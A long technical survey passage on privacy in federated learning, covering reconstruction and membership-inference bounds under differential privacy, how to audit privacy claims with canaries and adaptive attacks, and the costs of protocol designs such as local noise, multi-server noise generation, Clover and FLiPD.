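Suppose the attacker wants the four digits on a number plate in a training photograph and considers all 10,000 combinations equally likely. At ε = 8, the attacker succeeds at most 30% of the time. With nine unknown digits, the limit is three in a million.

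Kulynych and colleagues proved a tighter limit that uses the whole membership curve, with κ in place of the false positive rate. For Gaussian noise, it gives these maximum chances of exact reconstruction.

| What the attacker still has to find out | Chance of guessing it without the output | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 photographs | 10% | 16% | 65% | nearly 100% |
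| Four digits | 0.01% | 0.03% | 2% | 99.8% |
| Nine digits | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0007% | 75% |
| Thirty digits | 10⁻³⁰ | negligible | negligible | 0.00009% |

At ε = 50, the noise can still protect thirty unknown digits, but it offers little protection for a phone number and cannot hide whether a client took part.

For images, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, measure privacy by ρ, which equals μ²/2 for Gaussian noise. They found that reconstruction becomes possible when ρ is roughly as large as d, the number of independent values in the record. If these values follow a normal distribution, their bound on the attacker's squared error simplifies to

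error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d) × the error of always guessing the average.

At ε = 50, ρ is about 22. A small colour image has 3,072 values. If they all varied independently, the attacker's error would be at least 98.6% of the error from guessing the average. But neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If the attacker knew that the record could vary in only ten directions, this minimum would fall to 1.2%.

The minimum error applies to any private system. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues attacked linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, to show that reconstruction succeeds above the threshold. They again assumed an attacker who knows all the other records. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack that used only ten directions eventually stopped improving because ten directions cannot represent a whole photograph.

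ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, calculated it for the standard method of training with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise. They gave the attacker ten candidate records and kept ε at 4. When each training step used 1% of the records, the chance of picking the right candidate was at most about 20%. When each step used 99%, the limit was about 35%. Their attack reached about 15% and 32%.

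Membership inference and reconstruction become more alike as the attacker rules out candidates. Balle and colleagues proved that a system must be differentially private if it protects well enough against exact reconstruction for every possible pair of candidates. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) also links the two threats and shows that whole training records can be recovered.

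### Why do measured attacks fall short of the bound?

Part of the gap comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions that the attacker knows everyone else's data and that the target's update has the full length c. The calculated bound can also be loose. Kulynych and colleagues examined state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has ε = 10.6. A standard conversion suggests that the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute by more than 99 percentage points. For the same noise, an earlier, more careful method gives 73 points, and theirs gives 52.

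Weak attacks also widen the gap between the proven bound and what attacks achieve. Balle and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct a training image from the weights of a finished model. This attack failed against models trained with any reasonable amount of privacy noise. Hayes and colleagues later used the noisy gradients from every training step and reconstructed images far more accurately at large ε. Their attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

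The next attack calculated gradients for each candidate on a shortlist of ten and chose the one whose gradients best matched the noisy ones. At ε = 1, 10 and 100, its success on CIFAR-10 nearly reached the proven limit. Someone who had tested only the first attack would have thought the system much safer than it was. The later attacks are also more relevant to federated learning, because the server sees a noisy sum in every round.

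Attacks on updates without noise have improved just as abruptly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100 records, even with full control of the model's weights. The paper's own attack, which borrows from the theory of erasure-correcting codes used to rebuild missing data, recovers 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 just by observing an honestly trained model. It also exceeds limits that earlier theory set for attacks of this type. Unlike differential privacy's guarantee, those limits did not cover every possible attack.

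Worst-case assumptions and weak attacks can only make measured leakage smaller than the bound. Unless it is due to chance in a small test, leakage above the bound means that the attacker has violated the proof's assumptions or that the system has a bug. For example, an attacker can violate the assumptions by using Sybil clients that add no noise, and Fu and Wang exploited a bug that left gaps in scaled noise.

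Suppose a system is meant to add noise with σ = 1, which limits any attack to a true positive rate of 1.8% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If a test attack reaches only 0.3%, a stronger attack could still reach up to 1.8%. If an attack reaches 14% in a large test, the system does not provide the intended guarantee. Noise at half the intended strength would explain that result.

### Is a large ε worth having?

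Supporters of a large ε point out that a small one can make the model much less accurate. Hayes and colleagues took an image classifier trained on ImageNet without privacy protection and adapted it to CIFAR-10. It reached 62% accuracy at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 10 and 91% at ε = 100, compared with 94% without noise. The earlier training made the task easier. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) criticises this common set-up because the supposedly public and private images overlap. Cyffers also cites 39% accuracy on ImageNet with fully private training at ε = 8, compared with around 90% without privacy.

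The loss of accuracy may be unnecessary if participation is not a secret. For example, membership in a social network is often public, while the photographs people share privately are not. According to *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025), it is well known that weak privacy settings still protect against reconstruction, and that developers could therefore use them when membership does not need to be hidden.

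In Cyffers's example, each person reports one of 3,790 emojis and randomises the answer. At ε = 1.1, the report is wrong 99.92% of the time. Reporting the true emoji 75% of the time requires an ε of about 9.3. With only two possible answers, ε = 1.1 would allow 75% truthful reports.

In federated learning, ε can also be large simply because the developer trusts the server less. Cyffers explains that the same noise gives an ε roughly √n times as large against a server that sees each of n clients' updates as against someone who sees only the combined result. With 10,000 clients, an ε of 1 for the combined result corresponds to about 100 for a single update. The system with the smaller ε could therefore be the one that requires more trust in the server.

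*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that attacks demonstrated under controlled conditions do not show the risk in realistic deployments. This objection is reasonable because many attacks on federated learning used small batches or small models, or combined several assumptions that help the attacker.

Critics reply that resistance to today's attacks is not a guarantee. In experiments on artificial data tables generated from real ones, *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) found that reconstruction stopped improving at a fairly small ε, while membership inference kept improving up to ε = 1,000. The paper warns that this ceiling is "measured, not promised" and notes that a system with an ε of only 2.2 can still report a sensitive yes-or-no answer correctly 90% of the time.

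A large ε can also create a false impression of safety. Cyffers describes Apple's first use of differential privacy, which had an advertised budget of 1 but allowed 16 per day. After a few days, the total was too large to be a meaningful guarantee. A failed attack can mislead in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' tests, noise stopped trap weights even though its ε was above 100 million, which is also too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

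The two sides agree more than they seem to. Cyffers defends a large ε but argues that measures based only on known attacks are unlikely to remain valid, and that anyone who proposes an alternative to differential privacy should have to justify it. The two sides disagree about what the developer may claim. A reconstruction bound with a stated κ is a proof and can justify an ε far too large to hide membership, but a failed attack cannot replace that proof.

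The weak point of this argument is κ, because the developer does not control what the attacker knows. If the attacker wants a nine-digit number and ε = 8, the chance of success is at most 0.0007%. If a leak elsewhere then narrows the possibilities to ten, the limit rises to 65%, even though the system has not changed. A large ε is therefore easier to defend for whole photographs than for typed text, where attackers may look for a short code or choose between two possible diagnoses. The limits on membership inference do not have this weakness, since they already assume that the attacker knows the target's record.

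### Can risk be estimated without running an attack?

Some researchers calculate the risk of reconstruction from the update itself, so the result does not depend on how good current attacks are. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) derives a minimum error for the attacker. It treats an attacker without prior knowledge as unbiased, meaning that the guesses would average out to the true record over many draws of the noise. According to the paper, real attacks are unlikely to be unbiased because they use prior knowledge, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Their error may therefore be smaller than the minimum for unbiased attackers.

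Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Risk to Resilience*, propose Invertibility Loss (InvLoss), the smallest error with which an attacker could turn an update back into the record. They approximate the update as G·x, where x is the record and the matrix G lists how strongly each entry of the update reacts to each entry of the record. They then split the record into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, starting with the one that affects the update most. An attacker who recovers the first k directions loses only the rest, so

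InvLoss ≤ (vₖ₊₁·x)² + (vₖ₊₂·x)² + … + C,

where C covers the error of the approximation. For example, suppose the record is (0.6, 0.8) and the update reacts strongly to the first number but only weakly to the second. An attacker who recovers only the first number has a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64.

This inequality gives an upper bound on the best attacker's error, whereas a privacy guarantee requires a lower bound. A small value suggests that accurate reconstruction may be possible, but a large value does not prove safety, because the true InvLoss could be much smaller. Even that evidence is approximate, because G depends on the target record, which a real attacker does not have. Xu and colleagues give a lower bound for defences that delete parts of the update, but it relies on the same approximation.

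Xu and colleagues also turned the bound into a risk score between 0 and 1, called InvRE, and tested it in a setting without secure aggregation, where the server sees a single client's update. Images with higher scores were generally easier to reconstruct, but the correlation between the score and the reconstruction error on individual images was only −0.41 to −0.67. The score explained 17% to 45% of the variation in error. They consider scores below 0.15 low-risk because existing attacks produced unrecognisable images in that range, but a better attack could make that threshold unsafe.

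The same calculation also determines where to add noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.2% with the method for gradients and 70.7% with ordinary noise, and the tested attack produced slightly worse images against the method. But the method adds no noise in the directions that affect the update most, so an attacker who knows this could read the update exactly in those directions and ignore the rest. The method therefore cannot guarantee differential privacy for any useful ε and δ, even though it performed better than ordinary noise against the tested attack.

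## How should a claim of strong protection be tested against adaptive attackers?

A fair test uses attacks designed for the defence being tested and aims them at the clients or records easiest to expose. It then compares the results with what the best possible attack could achieve if the system worked as claimed. Many published tests do not meet this standard.

### Three errors that make a defence look private

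*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences that have no privacy proof and found three common errors in earlier tests. Evaluators averaged the attack's success over all records, used attacks that ignored how the defence works, and compared the defence with a poorly tuned version of differential privacy.

To show what averaging can hide, they describe a "name and shame" defence that publishes whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy. But with 25,000 training records, an attacker who identifies only this one has a true positive rate of 0.004%, and adding more records lowers it further.

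Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues measured the risk for each CIFAR-10 image separately, using 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 4% of the training images on average, but it detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Mislabelled images, such as humans labelled "truck", and unusual ones, such as a boat on land, were among the easiest to detect.

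Training 20,000 models for every test would take far too much computing power. Aerni and colleagues instead use canaries, which are records that an evaluator inserts because they should be especially easy to detect. (Pasquini and colleagues used the same word for a part of the model that reacts to one record.) They trained 64 models and added each of 500 canaries to the training data of a random half. An attacker then guesses whether each canary was used to train each model, which makes 32,000 guesses. The canary was absent in 16,000 of these, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means 16 false alarms.

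The choice of canaries strongly affects the measured true positive rate. The 500 most exposed real images gave a rate of only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few. Images with random wrong labels came close to the 99.9% rate of the single most exposed image. Canaries should also not help the model learn other canaries. If all 500 were boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and no single picture would stand out.

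### Adapting the attack to the defence

Aerni and colleagues started from LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack. The attacker trains many models, some with the target record and some without, and scores how confidently each one classifies the record. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the rest. Suppose the scores average 6 with the record and 2 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5 from the model under attack is then about 55 times as likely if the record was in its training data as if it was not.

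One of the defences, HAMP, hides this signal by replacing the model's confidence values with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. The adapted attack ignores confidence and instead submits 18 shifted and flipped versions of the image to check which ones the model classifies correctly.

Another defence trains most of the network without labels, by teaching it to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. The adapted attack measures this similarity directly, since it tends to be higher for images from the training data. Mislabelled images make poor canaries here because labels aren't used to train this part of the network, so the researchers used images from a different dataset.

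SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data and uses their predictions to train the final model. For each record, it uses only the models that did not train on that record. Its designers proved that these predictions reveal nothing about whether the record was present if the attacker queries only that record. But if the record is mislabeled and the training data contains a near-copy of it, models that learned the wrong label can pass it on through their predictions for the copy.

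The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. SimCLR and MoCo are two versions of the defence that trains without labels. DP-SGD is the standard method of training with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise.

| Defence | Standard attack, averaged over records | Adapted attack on canaries | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss (stops the training error from falling too far) | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
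| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| SimCLR | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| MoCo | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD (trains the final model on artificial images) | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |

DFKD looked the most private of the five defences in the standard test but was the second worst in the adapted one. SELENA's rate stayed near 50% only because each canary's copy was present half the time. When the copy was always present, the rate rose to 99.7%.

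None of the earlier tests had compared these defences with a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate, partly because evaluators wanted the DP-SGD model to have a meaningful ε. Aerni and colleagues argue that this requirement is unfair, since the other defences have no guarantee. They instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and accepted an ε above 3,000 for the medium-accuracy version and above 100 million for the high-accuracy one. At about 88% accuracy, HAMP leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD. DP-SGD's advantage disappeared near 92% accuracy, where SELENA was more accurate and more private.

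Aerni and colleagues trained every model centrally, on one dataset, and their attacker saw at most the finished model. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that attackers in federated learning are often insiders who see gradients and successive versions of the model. The good results for DP-SGD therefore don't show that so little noise would protect federated updates. At an ε above 100 million, a server that sees every noisy sum could detect a known update almost without error.

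The three corrections still apply to federated learning. An evaluator should measure the risk for the most exposed client, adapt the attack to the defence and compare defences at equal accuracy. The attack also has to change, because an insider can look for the target's update in each round's sum instead of studying how the finished model classifies a record.

### How much can an audit prove?

A privacy audit turns measured attack success into a statistical lower bound on the true ε. Differential privacy limits the true positive rate to e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ, so

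ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose an auditor runs a system 500 times with a canary and 500 times without it. The attack detects the canary 250 times and raises no false alarms. The measured rates would give an infinite ε, because the false positive rate is zero. But if the actual false positive rate were 0.74%, 500 trials would still have a 2.5% chance of producing no false alarms. Similarly, the actual true positive rate could be as low as 45.5%. These cautious values give ln(0.455/0.0074), so the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least 4.1.

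If the noise should be Gaussian, the auditor can also use the curve of Dong and colleagues to calculate the smallest μ that fits the results:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate).

The next table applies both formulas, with 95% confidence and a negligible δ.

| Canary detected, out of 500 | False alarms, out of 500 | ε is at least | μ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
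| 250 | 0 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 250 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The second formula can reveal a fault that the first would not. Suppose the developer claims σ = 1, which gives μ = 1 and ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An audit result of ε ≥ 4.1 is consistent with this claim, but μ ≥ 2.3 contradicts it. If μ were 1, no attack with a false positive rate of 0.74% could have a true positive rate above 7.5%, but this attack's is at least 45.5%. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how recent audits have moved from testing one (ε, δ) pair to testing the whole curve.

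Even a perfect attack cannot demonstrate an ε above 4.9 with 500 trials each way, so a system with no noise could get the same result as one with ε = 5. Demonstrating an ε of 8 would take a perfect attack about 11,000 trials each way. A low result also doesn't confirm a low ε, because the canary or the attack may be weak.

An auditor who tries many canaries and reports only the best result will sometimes find a violation by chance. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for generating synthetic data, addresses this by fixing the attack before the final trials and dividing the 5% risk of error among all the canaries and bounds. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software toolkit for audits, has a method that takes the upper end of the confidence interval at each detection threshold and reports the highest. That figure can warn of possible leakage, but it cannot prove that a system exceeds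 its stated ε.

These audits take a lot of computation because they train the model many times. A standard audit needs far more than 100 training runs, according to *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026). Newer audits put many canaries into a single run, including or leaving out each one at random, and count how often the attack correctly guesses which were included. The canaries can interfere with each other, which weakens the audit. Dagréou and colleagues adjust the canaries to reduce this interference, using as little as a hundredth of the computation of earlier canary design methods.

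*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also designs canaries by optimisation. Under the better of two audit procedures, these canaries gave lower bounds several times higher than ordinary ones did. The improvement was less consistent at ε = 1, where strong noise hides most of the evidence.

### Audits built for federated learning

A federated model can take days or weeks to train on people's phones, so repeating the training hundreds of times is impractical. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) avoids this by auditing single rounds. A rogue client holds one canary record, an image or text designed so that its gradient points in a different direction from the other clients' updates. The client designs the canary by simulating those updates with public data, which takes at most ten minutes on a laptop.

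The server then freezes the model and runs 100 extra rounds with different groups of clients, including the canary in about half of the rounds. For each round, the auditor measures how far the noisy sum points in the direction of the canary's update. The auditor then converts the error rates for detecting the canary into an ε for one round and extrapolates to the full training run.

For a face-image model with a proven ε of 50, the audit found an ε of about 6. Single-round results were also typically four to five times below the proven limit. But 100 rounds cannot show a single-round ε above 3.89, even with a perfect attack. The extrapolation assumes that each client joins each round independently at random, which rarely happens in practice. The attacker is a client with one record who faces an honest server, so the gap is weak evidence of protection against a server that alters models or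 adds sybils.

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit that runs during a model's normal training. The auditor adds canary clients, which send updates of full length c in random directions. In a model with millions of weights, these directions are almost perpendicular to each other and to the real updates. The auditor then measures the cosine similarity between each canary's update and the finished model.

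The similarities of canaries that never took part form a bell curve centred close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for a model with d weights. The auditor can calculate this curve instead of training more models without the canary. The similarities of the canaries that did take part form a second bell curve, and the auditor estimates ε from the distance between the two. To apply the method to the sums from every round, the auditor takes each canary's highest similarity in any round and compares it with the highest similarities of canaries that were never sent.

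Andrew and colleagues first checked the method on single Gaussian releases with a million entries. The average estimates were 10.0, 2.96 and 0.99 for true ε values of 10, 3 and 1. They then trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million weights for 2,048 rounds, adding 1,000 canary clients to 341,000 real ones. Each client took part once. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

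| Noise multiplier σ | Calculated ε | Estimate from all rounds | 95% lower bound from all rounds | Estimate from the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 382 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 89 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.23 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The estimate can exceed the lower bound's ceiling of 6.24 because it extrapolates from the fitted curves. It can also be too high, as in the first row, where it exceeds the calculated ε. Andrew and colleagues warn that the estimate is not a formal bound on privacy loss.

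The last row shows why an audit must assume the right attacker. The estimate of 2.7 comes from an auditor who searches all 2,048 rounds for a sign of the canary. A server already knows which round the target joined. With σ = 0.23, μ is about 4.3 in that round, so the server could detect up to 89% of targets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The even lower estimates from the finished model apply only to outsiders. The estimates rose sharply when canaries took part two, four or eight times, so an audit in which each client joins once would understate the risk for frequent participants.

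### A test plan for the combined defences

The evaluator should begin by stating what must stay secret and who the attacker is. *SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (2026), which surveys federated learning where devices hand over part of their training, also records how many rounds the attacker observes, what else the attacker knows and which leaks the system permits. According to the survey, protection in one mode of operation may fail when an attacker combines observations from several modes.

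The evaluator can then test the clipping, rounding, noise and masking without training a model, so it is practical to run many thousands of trials. In each trial, simulated clients submit known updates, with or without the target's. The evaluator runs the best attack against Gaussian noise, which subtracts all the other updates from the total and measures how far the remainder points in the direction of the target's update.

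The table gives a correct system's limits for the earlier example with M = 100 and σ = 1. Each row changes one condition.

| Change to the system | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Possible cause of a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | Noise is too weak or predictable |
| 50 clients are sybils or reveal their noise | 18% | Some honest clients' noise is missing |
| 99 clients are sybils or reveal their noise | Nearly 100% | None, because the system offers almost no protection here |
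| Other clients receive a model with zero gradient | 9.2% | Clients add no noise when their update is zero |
| The target takes part in 10 rounds | 79% | Noise repeats or cancels between rounds |
| The sums with and without the target differ by one step of the number format | 1.0% | The noise has gaps |

If the developer promises full protection against 50 colluders, the limit in the second row should be 9.2% instead of 18%. In this test, the colluders should add their noise as usual and then tell the attacker its value. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) analyses such an attack on a system where all clients contribute encrypted noise, including those not training in the current round.

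The evaluator should also combine the changes. Fifty sybils alone raise the limit to 18%, and ten rounds alone raise it to 79%, but together they raise it to 98%. If a system correlates noise across rounds, the evaluator should repeat an old round with only sybils and check whether this helps uncover the earlier noise.

Before relying on a low result, the evaluator should deliberately introduce a fault and check that the attack detects it. For example, halving the noise should raise the rate in the first row from 9.2% to 37% (from about 46 detections in 500 trials to about 185). If the attack doesn't show this increase, it would probably miss a real fault of the same size.

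According to a European Data Protection Board opinion summarised in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and developers should assess how likely it is that someone could still be identified. The Board also expects them to document their protections and check regularly that these work.

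Brännvall and colleagues propose membership inference attacks for this purpose. They consider a record forgotten if no one can reliably tell whether it was in the training data, which they test with LiRA. Relying on LiRA alone is dangerous, as HAMP shows, because LiRA detected only 2.1% of HAMP's training records before Aerni and colleagues adapted the attack and the canaries.

### Applying the plan to DDP-SA

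*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) concludes that its method, DDP-SA, protects privacy better than either noise or secure aggregation alone. DDP-SA splits each client's noisy update among several servers. The paper discusses four kinds of inference attack but does not test DDP-SA against any of them. Its experiments trained a three-parameter model on artificial data that follow the rule y = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with two to six clients.

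The first step of the plan shows that the paper describes its guarantee as client-level but sets the noise for a single record. Each client clips every record's gradient so that the absolute values of its entries sum to at most Δ, adds up the clipped gradients, and then adds Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε. With six clients and 6,000 training records, each client has 1,000 records, which together can change the sum by up to 1,000Δ. An ε of 0.1 per round for one record can therefore mean an ε of 100 per round for a client.

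Sybils and missing noise do not break the record-level guarantee, because each client's noise is enough on its own to meet the stated ε. But that ε of 0.1 covers only one round. Over the 2,436 rounds of training, the paper's formula gives a total ε of about 49 for δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose one record's gradient has size Δ in the same parameter every round, and the attacker knows all the other gradients. With six honest clients, the attacker could detect this record about 5% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the other five clients revealed their noise, the detection rate would rise to about 96%.

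Wei and colleagues exclude attackers who break the protocol, so their analysis does not cover altered models. Such models could keep the target record's gradient at full size and bring an attack closer to these limits.

A test should also examine the clipping threshold, Δ, which the researchers set to the median size of the unclipped gradients over the whole training run. This median depends on the private data, but the privacy calculation does not include what it reveals. Testing the number format would also be useful, because the proof assumes exact Laplace noise but the clients round their noisy gradients to ten decimal places.

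DDP-SA and local differential privacy should be equally accurate, because both used the same clipping, noise and optimiser, and splitting an update among servers does not change the sum. Yet DDP-SA explained 96.7% of the variation in the test data and local differential privacy only 93.6%. The difference must come from chance or from something else in the experiment, so it does not support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that DDP-SA can use a smaller ε for the same accuracy.

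## Which changes to the protocol remove the attacks, and what do they cost?

Most attacks on the combined defences exploit the fact that each client relies on other clients for nearly all of its noise, and the server chooses those clients. A designer can end this dependence by having each client add enough noise to protect itself, by having several independent servers add the noise, or by running the aggregation on hardware that its owner cannot tamper with. Having each client protect itself reduces accuracy, using several servers works only if they do not collude, and using tamper-proof hardware requires trust in its manufacturer.

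### Local noise

Under local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to meet the privacy guarantee by itself, so attacks that use sybils, revealed noise shares or altered models cannot exceed the privacy bound. Each client can also track its total privacy loss across rounds and stop participating when it reaches a limit. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) provides this tracking for each client. It also notes that systems with local noise still assume the server adds up the updates honestly. A dishonest server cannot remove the noise, but it can send every client a bad model.

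Capano and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten types of clothing, with 100 clients in each round. Without noise, the model's accuracy was 85.4%.

| Source of the noise | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 3 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client protects itself (local noise) | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.7% |
| Clients add shares that allow for 50 colluders | 69.5% | 79.9% | 82.3% |
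| Noise added once to the sum | 78.0% | 81.6% | 82.7% |

On handwritten digits, accuracy with local noise was 39.6% at ε = 1 and 69.6% at ε = 8. The 39.6% is far above the 15.2% for noise shares that allow for 99 colluders, although both designs should produce the same total noise. Different settings may explain the gap, since raising the clipping norm from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in one test with 99 colluders.

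Local noise distorts the average update less in rounds with more clients. With 10,000 clients, the noise level in the average is σc/√10,000, or 0.01σc, the same as when noise is added once to the sum of 100 clients' updates. Local noise is therefore more practical for a company with millions of phones than for a group of ten hospitals.

### Noise generated by servers

A separate server can draw the noise for the whole round and add it to the encrypted sum. This gives the same accuracy as central differential privacy, and Capano and colleagues estimate that it lengthens a round by only about 10%. The noise server may see either the noise or the noisy result, but not both, since it could subtract one from the other to recover the exact sum. The protection also fails if the noise server shares the noise with the server that receives the result.

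Drynx, a system for statistics and machine learning on distributed data, reduces this risk. Its servers shuffle a list of encrypted noise values and use the first, so whoever drew the values does not know which one went into the result. If the list has n values, the chance of guessing the right one is 1/n. Keeping that chance at a typical δ of 10⁻⁵ would require about 100,000 values, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the list.

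With secure multi-party computation, no server learns the noise. Capano and colleagues timed one training round on a fast local network, using a model with about 90,000 weights.

| | Clients add noise shares | Servers generate the noise jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate the noise | 0.005 s | 2.87 s |
| Time for the whole round | 0.25 s | 3.11 s |

Generating the noise jointly made the round about 12 times slower but added less than three seconds, which matters little if phones need minutes to train and upload their updates. Capano and colleagues still consider it impractical for federated learning. The delay is longer when the servers are far apart. The next table shows how long the servers took to generate noise over a simulated long-distance network.

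| Servers | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise | Whole-number Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all following the protocol | 6.2 s | 18.6 s | 233 s |
| Three, of which one may cheat | 7.4 s | 18.8 s | 262 s |
| Two, of which one may cheat | 35 s | 107 s | 1,638 s |

For Gaussian noise, protecting against one cheating server out of three makes the calculation take only 1% longer. With two servers, the honest one has no other honest server to rely on, and the calculation takes almost six times as long as with three.

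The Gaussian noise was faster, but it may not give a valid privacy guarantee, because noise that the servers draw first and scale afterwards has the gaps that Fu and Wang exploited. Whole-number noise avoids these gaps but took more than 12 times as long in these tests. Fu and Wang's faster whole-number sampler suggests that better algorithms can remove most of the extra time.

Servers can also draw noise shares separately, as clients do. This takes almost no time, and a few servers produce much less surplus noise than many clients. If each of two servers must add enough noise to protect the clients by itself, the total noise has 1.41 times the necessary standard deviation, compared with ten times for 100 clients under the same rule.

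Capano and colleagues tested this idea in outsourced learning, where clients encrypt their data and the servers do all the training on the encrypted records. The servers see neither the updates nor the model, so they cannot apply gradient inversion. With two servers, accuracy on digits at ε = 1 was 95.4%, almost the same as with noise generated once (95.6%). But a single training step on 500 records took about 1,240 seconds. PEA, an earlier system, achieved a speed-up of about 100× by having clients extract features from their images first, so the servers only had to train a simple model.

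### Can servers check each other?

A cheating server may add up the updates wrongly or manipulate its noise. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) presents Clover, a three-server system that tolerates one cheating server as long as no servers collude. To save bandwidth, each client sends only the largest entries of its update, often 1% or fewer, and hides their values and positions.

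Each server in Clover adds noise with half the variance that the privacy guarantee requires. Any two servers together add enough, so the guarantee still holds if one server subtracts its own noise. The total noise has a standard deviation 22% higher than necessary. Sybil clients cannot weaken the noise because clients do not add any.

To detect tampering, each client multiplies each entry of its update by its own secret random number and attaches the sum as a short tag. For the update (2, 4) and the secret numbers (3, 5), the tag is 2×3 + 4×5 = 26. The servers rearrange the update and the secret numbers in the same way, without seeing either, then recalculate the tag. If one server changes the 4 to a 5, the new tag is 31 instead of 26, and the other servers stop the round. Finally, all three servers compare fingerprints of the new model.

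Clover also checks the noise. To test server 1, server 2 adds its own random values to server 1's noise, and server 3 compares the distribution of the totals with the expected one. Each total reveals some information about server 1's noise, although Xu and colleagues state that it reveals none. If a total is 10, for example, the best guess for each of the two values is 5, and the variance of each is half what it was before the total was known.

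If each server checks one other server in this way, the noise that a curious server cannot remove has three-quarters of the intended variance, which makes μ about 15% higher than stated. The servers could correct this by raising each one's variance from a half to two-thirds of the required level. The check mainly prevents a server from ruining the model with excessive noise. It is not necessary for privacy, because two honest servers already supply enough noise.

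Protecting Clover against a cheating server multiplied the traffic between its servers by 2.67 and their running time by at most 3.67, compared with the basic version. Clients sent almost no additional data. Xu and colleagues leave attacks by clients out of scope.

*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) uses two servers to filter harmful updates and add noise. Its protection holds only if both servers follow the protocol and do not collude. Its main advantage is a small upload. For a model with 100,000 weights, each client sends 0.4 MB, the same as without protection, compared with 51.6 MB in ELSA, a similar system. In exchange, the two servers send each other 7 GB per round for 100 clients, nearly all of it for the filter.

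FLiPD's rule for setting the noise does not guarantee differential privacy. For each update, the servers total the number of bits by which it differs from each of the others. They remove updates with unusual totals and set the noise in proportion to the standard deviation of the totals. But two updates can have the same total and still be very different. For example, the updates 00, 01, 10 and 11 each differ from the other three by four bits in total, so the standard deviation is zero and the rule adds no noise. The system would need to clip the updates and set the noise from the clipping norm instead.

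Chandran and colleagues found that, even with the filter, accuracy on digits fell from 90.9% to 68.8% when 20% of clients deliberately mislabelled their data.

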